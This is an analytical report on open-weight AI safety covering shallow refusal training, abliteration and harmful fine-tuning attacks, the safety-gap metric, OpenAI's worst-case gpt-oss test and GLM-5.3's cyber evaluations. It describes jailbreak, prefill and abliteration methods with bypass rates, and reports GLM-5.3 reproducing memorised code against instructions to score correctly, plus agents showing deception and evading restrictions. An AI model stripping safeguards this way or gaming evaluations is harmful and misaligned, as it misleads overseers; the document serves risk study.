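Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. If it opens in some other way, the training does much less to prevent a harmful answer, which helps explain why prefill attacks work so often. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text further into the response and also improved resistance to prefilling. However, a model that resists prefilling may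 still lose its refusals when someone retrains it.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction, a pattern in a model's activations (its internal numbers), largely controlled refusal in each chat model they studied. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had almost always refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration builds this suppression into the weights without further training, so it takes less computing power than fine-tuning.

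*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more like each other than like refusals of unclear or impossible tasks. Strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect, apparently because all the refusals share a common core. But suppressing one direction left other components of refusal in place, so an abliterated model may still refuse some requests.

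Recognising harm also seems to be a separate process from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites evidence that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Yong and Bach's reasoning models similarly labelled requests as unsafe and then answered them. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals without removing its understanding of what is dangerous, and that understanding alone doesn't prevent harm.

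### Harmful and harmless fine-tuning

The best-known fine-tuning experiment dates from 2023, before open-weight reasoning models existed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. They did this to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

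Gomes correctly concludes that the weakness comes from fine-tuning rather than open release. However, OpenAI can still reject a customer's training data, while Meta cannot do so once someone has downloaded its model.

Removing refusals has not become noticeably harder since. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove current safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models under tampering, attributes the growing accessibility of such attacks to abliteration and to fine-tuning methods that need little computing power.

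Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's safety, even when users did not intend it. The reasoning model s1.1 lost many of its refusals after training on harmless reasoning examples. A developer might adapt a model for a legitimate purpose, weaken its safety by accident, and then publish it or offer it as a service. Malicious users could then use the weakened model without tampering with it themselves.

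### A fine-tuning attack on a distilled R1 model

Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) describe *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* as the first study of fine-tuning attacks on reasoning models. They trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model, on a small set of harmful questions and answers. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, after checking that none overlapped with the training data.

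| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 8B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 78% |

The attack clearly worked on both models. It is harder to tell whether reasoning made the distilled R1 more vulnerable, as Xu and colleagues suggest. The 18-point difference in the final rates has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is probably not due to chance. But many of Mistral's failures were irrelevant answers to questions it had misunderstood, so it may have been just as likely to comply but less capable of answering. The two models also come from different developers, so reasoning is only one of several differences between them.

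The 2% starting rate is much lower than the rates other researchers found for distilled R1 models. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, rated more than half of the 70-billion-parameter version's answers on AirBench as unsafe, though they used different requests and a strict standard. Xu and colleagues used Mistral 7B as a judge, found that it missed many harmful answers, and then reviewed all the outputs by hand.

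The attack changed the model's reasoning traces as well as its answers. Before the attack, the model usually identified the danger early in its reasoning and looked for a safe way to respond, although some traces contained harmful details. After the attack, it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. In some traces it adopted a profession, such as biomedical researcher or cybersecurity expert, and reasoned in that role. Yong and Bach saw similar excuses in models trained only on harmless reasoning problems, so these excuses are not a reliable sign that a model was trained on harmful data.

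Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one small reasoning model and did not check whether its detailed answers were correct. Others have since published modified copies of much larger models, but the advantage of the controlled experiment is that the same team measured the model before and after modifying it.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites several later studies, including Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. On that view, a model that learns to misbehave in one area will tend to misbehave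 in others unless something in the training prevents it.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looks for a related effect from reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers showed Qwen3 models worked examples of reasoning to imitate, some that relied on mental shortcuts and others that served as controls. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate rose by 10.0 points with the shortcuts and 8.7 with the controls. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it rose by 6.7 points with the shortcuts and 9.4 with the controls. Because the rate also rose with the controls, the experiment doesn't show that the shortcuts caused the increase. The researchers also changed only the prompts, so the results are weak evidence about retrained models.

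Emergent misalignment is probably a bigger problem for honest developers than for attackers. An attacker wants an obedient model, and a generally malicious one might also deceive its owner. But a business that fine-tunes a model on flawed data could change the model's behaviour in areas that nobody thinks to test.

### The safety gap

A compliance rate alone does not show how dangerous a modified model is, because the model may comply and get the answer wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore combine compliance with ability:

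usable capability = ability × compliance

safety gap = usable capability without safeguards − usable capability with safeguards

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions in a dangerous field correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its usable capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Someone then removes its refusals, which lowers its accuracy to 68% and raises compliance to 95%. Usable capability is now 0.68 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65, and the safety gap, the difference between the two values, is about 0.61. The model's usable capability for an attacker is about 18 times higher, although it has learned nothing new and is slightly less accurate.

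Dombrowski and colleagues measured ability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A direct test of usable capability, with realistic dangerous questions and answers from experts, would be better, but they know of none, and publishing one would be risky. To measure compliance, they used the distilled R1 70B to write 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

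The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions about biology. After they removed the safeguards, compliance rose as high as 95% and accuracy barely changed. Fine-tuning generally lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Abliteration caused almost no loss of quality.

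The safety gap widened with model size in both families. In biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. If every model complied with 5% of requests before tampering and 95% afterwards, those accuracies would give gaps of about 0.50 and 0.77. Removing refusals exposes more capability in the larger models because they are more accurate. With the safeguards in place, usable capability stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the models, whatever their size, so a test of the released versions alone would make the largest model look about as safe as the smallest.

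The formula probably understates how fast the gap grows. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%, and if it complies with every request, the formula gives it a usable capability of 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%. The largest model then scores about twice as high as the smallest, compared with about 1.5 times as high before the correction.

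Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is only a proxy. The formula overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering harmful questions than at picking the right option in harmless ones. They studied only two model families, and neither consists of reasoning models. The pattern probably carries over to R1 and its successors, because fine-tuning removed refusals from the distilled R1 just as easily, but nobody has shown this with the toolkit's measurements.

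A model with poor safeguards has a small safety gap, because the gap measures how much danger the safeguards hide. For example, if a model has an ability of 0.70 and already complies with 90% of dangerous requests, tampering can add almost nothing, so its gap is close to zero. It is still much more dangerous on release than a model with strong refusals and a large gap. Usable capability without safeguards is therefore more informative about an open-weight model than the gap.

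### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but an attacker with more money could also train it to do more. OpenAI tried such training on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight reasoning models, before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

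They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. In the first part of the study, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The original model later showed excellent resistance to jailbreaks in FlagEval's evaluation, scoring 0% at every reasoning setting, but this resistance did not protect it against retraining.

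In the second part, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with specialist data and a web browser. The table compares the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Subject | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
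|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | practical know-how that is hard to find in print | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | stages in creating a biological threat | worse | no clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | failures in unpublished procedures | worse | better than all three |

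The modified model scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, but below it on debugging protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. This result is more concerning than the abstract's statement that the model "underperforms" o3.

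Training for cyberattacks raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed these results mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which extra cybersecurity training did not fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not on a live system where someone might notice.

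OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and the study contributed to its decision to release it. The study's approach is better than testing only whether the released version refuses harmful requests, which is what most developers had reported. But the conclusion depends on several choices made in the study.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged below the "High" level of risk in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. But OpenAI had recently begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model about as capable as o3 is below High only if OpenAI was right to place o3 there, and scores on question sets are an uncertain guide to how much a novice could do with a model's help.

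Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' scores in the study are only a lower bound on their worst-case abilities. The comparison therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss adds, which supports the decision to release it. For the same reason, the study does not show how dangerous a modified R1 would be.

The researchers also list reasons why they may have fallen short of the true worst case. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biological material from the pre-training data, and the researchers did not test what would happen if an attacker added it back. They suspect this would bring no quick gains, because o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology data, did no better relative to its general ability.

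A more serious limitation is that the study estimated what a capable attacker could do in mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when better data, tools and training methods exist. A worst-case estimate for an open-weight model is therefore a forecast, and OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss if that forecast is too low.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Capabilities have advanced quickly since that study, particularly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

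AISI got these figures by looking for an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks testing skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models in a simulated corporate network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well in them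 might still fail against a well-protected company.

The American agency CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability. Two government institutes using different tests have thus found a lag of around half a year or less.

AISI's range comes from separate comparisons of two recent open models, and the lag could easily change. AISI warned that it could not predict from the estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump it had seen in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not repeated it by July. AISI and CAISI placed K3 significantly below the newest closed models in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The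 Decoder. By late September, however, Anthropic researchers were comparing GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

Cost may matter as much as the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' listed prices. Because V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper, an attacker using it could afford many more failed attempts. Anyone running a model on their own hardware would pay a different amount, and AISI ran the open models through other providers.

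AISI's tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards" because the open models rarely refused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, and that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

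That last detail makes it unclear how SaferAI compared the two models' cyber abilities. The Next Web based its account on TechCrunch's reporting, so it gives few details of the method. SaferAI's finding of no refusals also seems to conflict with CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. The difference is probably due to the type of task. CAISI also saw no refusals when it asked for working exploits without stating any bad intent, and much of what SaferAI tested could have a legitimate use.

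Removing GLM-5.2's refusals might therefore add little to what an attacker could already get by asking in neutral terms. At least in cybersecurity, this is the low-gap, high-risk case described above.

### From capability to harm

A model that can do dangerous tasks doesn't necessarily make its users more dangerous. In the best experiment on this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked individually on five laboratory tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

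Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The internet group's rate was slightly higher, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

Other results were more favourable to language models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

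With only nine successes in total, the trial would have found a significant difference less than half the time even if language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but they could still have made a difference that it failed to detect.

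In the participants' chat logs, the models gave useful step-by-step help with cell culture but often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning, which may explain why the benefit was modest. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Those with access to language models thought less of them as the weeks passed.

Hong and colleagues used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial is reasonably relevant to open models, which run without such filters on a private computer. In mid-2025 the closed models were also more capable than the open ones, so an open model would probably have helped no more. But if open models trail by less than a year, the open models of late 2026 are likely to be more capable than those in the trial, and no comparable trial has tested them. The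 results also don't apply to trained biologists, who might spot a wrong sequence and use the rest.

Cybersecurity is different because an exploit is made of code, so a model that writes a working one has already done much of the equivalent of laboratory work. Skill still matters, though. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware seen so far was not very good, and that hackers were not yet skilled enough with these tools to do what they wanted. This is one consultant's impression, but it fits the results of the laboratory trial. In both fields, the people most eager for help may not be able to make full use of it, and people who already have some expertise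 pose a greater danger.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss on the basis of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If an attacker can download R1-0528 and remove its refusals, a second model of similar ability gives them little new. The second model may still bring considerable benefits to hospitals, universities and small companies. A developer that considers only a model's absolute capability might withhold it and prevent almost no harm.

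Gomes adds that restricting open models could move the risk elsewhere. People who cannot get a model from a regulated source may turn to foreign providers or unofficial copies, where regulators see less of what they do. His evidence comes largely from export controls on computer chips, which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. The comparison seems fair on evasion, since model files are easier to copy than chips are to smuggle. However, it applies only to models that already circulate, because outsiders cannot copy an unreleased model unless someone steals the weights.

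The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. A closed model with equal ability is a poor baseline if its filters and account checks stop most misuse. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This version is an upper bound on what closed models already allow, so using it as the baseline makes an open release appear to add less risk than a comparison with the protected product would.

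A release may also bring existing abilities to many more people if the model is cheaper, smaller or easier to modify. V4 Pro was behind GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests but cost far less to run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such differences.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. An open release that shortens the lag by three months gives defenders three months less to repair software, even if everything it offers would have become available anyway.

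The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers release open models in turn, each 3% more capable than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what was already available, because the previous release raised the baseline. But the tenth model is about 34% more capable than the first developer's baseline (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34).

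Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to a High or Critical level even if no single release adds much risk. However, a fixed limit on absolute risk can stop a developer from releasing a model that would add very little risk. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge one company's decision when the risk from existing models is tolerable, but it cannot establish whether that existing risk is tolerable.

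That condition was easier to accept for gpt-oss in August 2025 than a year later. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then require new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

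## GLM-5.3 and the spread of modified models

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019, according to CAISI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. GLM-5.3 is a useful case because its maker, an American government agency, a competitor and a security company have all tested it, and because people began publishing modified copies within days of its release.

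GLM-5.3 is a reasoning model with 753 billion parameters. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. The company describes the model's cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore intended to improve this ability, though the training may have worked better than it planned.

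The shared base also matters for estimates of what someone could do with an open model. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench, the exploit-development benchmark, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3 in about two months. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra cybersecurity training to estimate its worst-case risk, the scores barely changed. Z.ai has much more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so a criminal group probably couldn't have made the same gains. Even so, if a worst-case test finds little benefit from further training, that result may reflect the limits of the training more than the limits of the model.

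### The staged release

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. In its announcement, quoted by TraeAI, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skills help both attackers and defenders. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company said these protections could distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised security testing.

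A downloaded copy keeps only one of these protections, the training. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The delay may still help. Two weeks of testing may reveal weaknesses in the refusals while the developer can still fix them, and partners get a short head start on finding flaws in their own software. But the delay does not affect what people do to the weights after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

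Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. A stricter licence could have discouraged some companies from selling access to modified copies, but would have done little to stop someone already willing to commit a crime.

### How well GLM-5.3 attacks software

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published the report by Fasano and colleagues on 29 September. A month later, the AI security company Irregular released its own evaluation. Pogorelec (2026) describes it in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The table also includes Z.ai's own scores.

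| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | Fable 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: coverage score | 54.4 | Fable 5 78.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5 |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Binary Exploitation: full control-flow hijacks | 4 of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview 6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 0 |
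| Irregular | CyScenarioBench: multistage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10 in a separate test |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to show that it is better than the two American models. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, so each score has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. GLM-5.3 was well behind both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw as well as find one.

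Z.ai and Anthropic both used ExploitBench but counted different things. Z.ai used the coverage score, which gives a model credit for each capability it reaches on the way to an exploit. Anthropic counted only complete exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of its attempts, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 14%. The margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points, and probably more, because the 410 attempts covered far fewer distinct flaws. The two models may be equally good at building these exploits, or Mythos Preview may have a moderate lead.

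This is still a clear advance for open models. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any ExploitBench task, although that test was set up differently from Anthropic's.

The evidence from the Binary Exploitation test is weaker. In this test, a model tries to take full control of a program's execution, with open-source projects as targets. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic treats the increase from zero successes for GLM-5.2 to four for GLM-5.3 as crossing a threshold. But if the two models were equally good, all four successes would come from GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time by chance. The test supports Anthropic's reading mainly because its result agrees with those of the other tests.

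CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber benchmarks, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This fits Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. It also matches the short end of AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kumari (2026) points out in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been a bigger step forward for attackers without that access than a four-month lag suggests.

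### Finding new flaws

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. One of them had it examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers reported these flaws to the browser's maintainer. They also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for network devices.

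In another session, GLM-5.3 Flash received public information about two known flaws and chained them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took a researcher 20 minutes and the model eight hours, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

These sessions are more realistic than a benchmark, but there were only a few of them, and professional security researchers ran them. An expert may accomplish more in twenty minutes than a beginner would in a week. The sessions show that GLM-5.3 can save a skilled attacker a lot of time. None of the tests involved novices, so they don't show whether the model can enable someone without those skills to carry out an attack.

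Irregular's scenarios covered more stages of an attack. GLM-5.3 had to choose a path into a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one application to internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. Closed models completed nine of ten scenarios in one separate Irregular evaluation and all 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios differed, so the gap is hard to measure, but it is probably large.

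### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also raised a problem with tests of how well models find flaws in code. In one evaluation, which used open-source code with planted flaws, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory, and this contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The reconstructed code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

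A model that has memorized the original code can presumably spot a planted flaw by comparing it with the altered version. It can't do this with a flaw that was there from the start, because its training data included no clean version. Scores on planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 would do against real software. The browser session is better evidence because those flaws were previously unknown.

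In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this a form of reward hacking and advises organisations that deploy the model to check its reasoning and actions as well as its results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Unlike in some incidents at American companies, there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control.

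Z.ai did not immediately respond to The Straits Times' request for comment on Irregular's report.

### Getting past the refusals

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The range covers three different conditions, which Kumari describes:

| Condition | Model engaged with the harmful task |
|---|---|
| Direct malicious request | refused |
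| Request presented as an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Opening of the reasoning trace written by the tester | 92% |
| Abliterated copy | 100% |

The first two conditions require only a prompt, the third requires control of the reasoning trace, and the last requires access to the weights. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* rightly warns that because the conditions differed, the 100% figure does not mean that people can always break the released model's safeguards.

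The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. As in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, the closed models' results may partly reflect company filters, so they are better evidence about the products than about the models' training.

Irregular used the official release of GLM-5.3, and the model refused none of the offensive tasks, which suggests that attackers may not need any of these techniques. A simulated attack exercise looks much more like legitimate security work than Anthropic's direct request, which was openly malicious. CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

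### Removing the refusals

Fasano's team made its own abliterated copy. According to ITmedia, this took about 2,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and cost about $4,400. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. ITmedia's figure seems more reliable because ITmedia also reports the computing time, and the resulting $2 per GPU hour is a plausible rental price. The two cost estimates may cover different parts of the work.

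The abliterated copy refused about 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench and 2% of those in HarmBench, compared with more than 90% before abliteration. It refused 12% of the requests in StrongREJECT. The remaining refusals are consistent with the finding that refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activations.

The copy did about as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few per cent in some of the cyber evaluations. Compliance on HarmBench rose from less than 10% to about 98%. Because the copy lost almost no ability, the safety gap formula gives a rough estimate that usable capability on requests of that kind increased at least ninefold. The increase may be much smaller for cyberattacks, since the unmodified model already complied with everything Irregular asked.

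Anthropic also published an example of the abliterated model's output, in which the model recognised the risks of a harmful instruction and then followed it. The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's study had done the same.

Several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, and anyone could download them for free, so the cost of abliteration hardly matters for most people.

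### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 directly challenges Anthropic's approach. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued at the launch that advanced cyber defence tools should also be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams. A finding that open release is dangerous supports both Anthropic's policy and its business.

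This conflict of interest should not change the conclusion about capability much, because CAISI and Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested for cyberattacks. Z.ai itself said the model was capable enough to justify a delay, even though it had reason to reassure the public. It also had a reason to exaggerate, because a high score attracts customers, but its claims agree with Anthropic's.

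The evidence on safeguards is more limited. The bypass rates and the tests of the abliterated copy come from Anthropic alone, and only Irregular's report of no refusals gives some independent support. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which is too strong as a description of its training, since the model refuses more than 90% of the requests in two standard benchmarks and has clearly had some safety training. The description fits better once someone has the weights and a few thousand dollars to modify them.

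### Who can run it

GLM-5.3 is far too large for an ordinary computer, which makes it hard for a casual user to run a private copy at home. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, and the model needs more memory to run. Holding the parameters alone requires at least ten professional graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Renting makes this a much smaller obstacle. At the $2 per GPU hour implied by ITmedia's figures, ten processors cost about $20 an hour. The provider would have a record of the customer, which might deter some criminals, but they could get around this with stolen payment details or a careless provider. A state-backed group would have no difficulty obtaining the processors.

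People can also compress a model by storing each parameter with less precision, which is called quantization. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would need about 377 gigabytes and Flash about 160. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and nobody has published tests of how much attack ability a compressed and abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 keeps.

### Modified copies on Hugging Face

Most modified models circulate through the same sites as the originals. By early September, Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3, which are repackaged copies of the model, and three fine-tuned versions. Developers who fine-tune a model usually intend no harm.

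Estimates of how many models have been altered to weaken their refusals range from about 8,600 repositories to more than 15,000 across all model families. The totals differ because people count in different ways. A search for words such as "uncensored" misses modified models with ordinary names and may include some that were never effectively modified. Counting each compressed version separately can turn one modification into a dozen entries.

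The size of the modified models matters more than their number. Many are small enough to run on consumer hardware, which makes them much less capable than GLM-5.3. Because the safety gap widens with model size, a thousand abliterated versions of a small chat model may add less risk than one good abliterated version of a frontier model.

Download figures are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of the original GLM-5.3 in a month. If all of these were complete copies at one byte per parameter, they would total about 309 million gigabytes. The model also needs a rack of expensive processors to run, so it's much more likely that many of the downloads were partial or automated requests, for example from servers that fetch the files each time they start.

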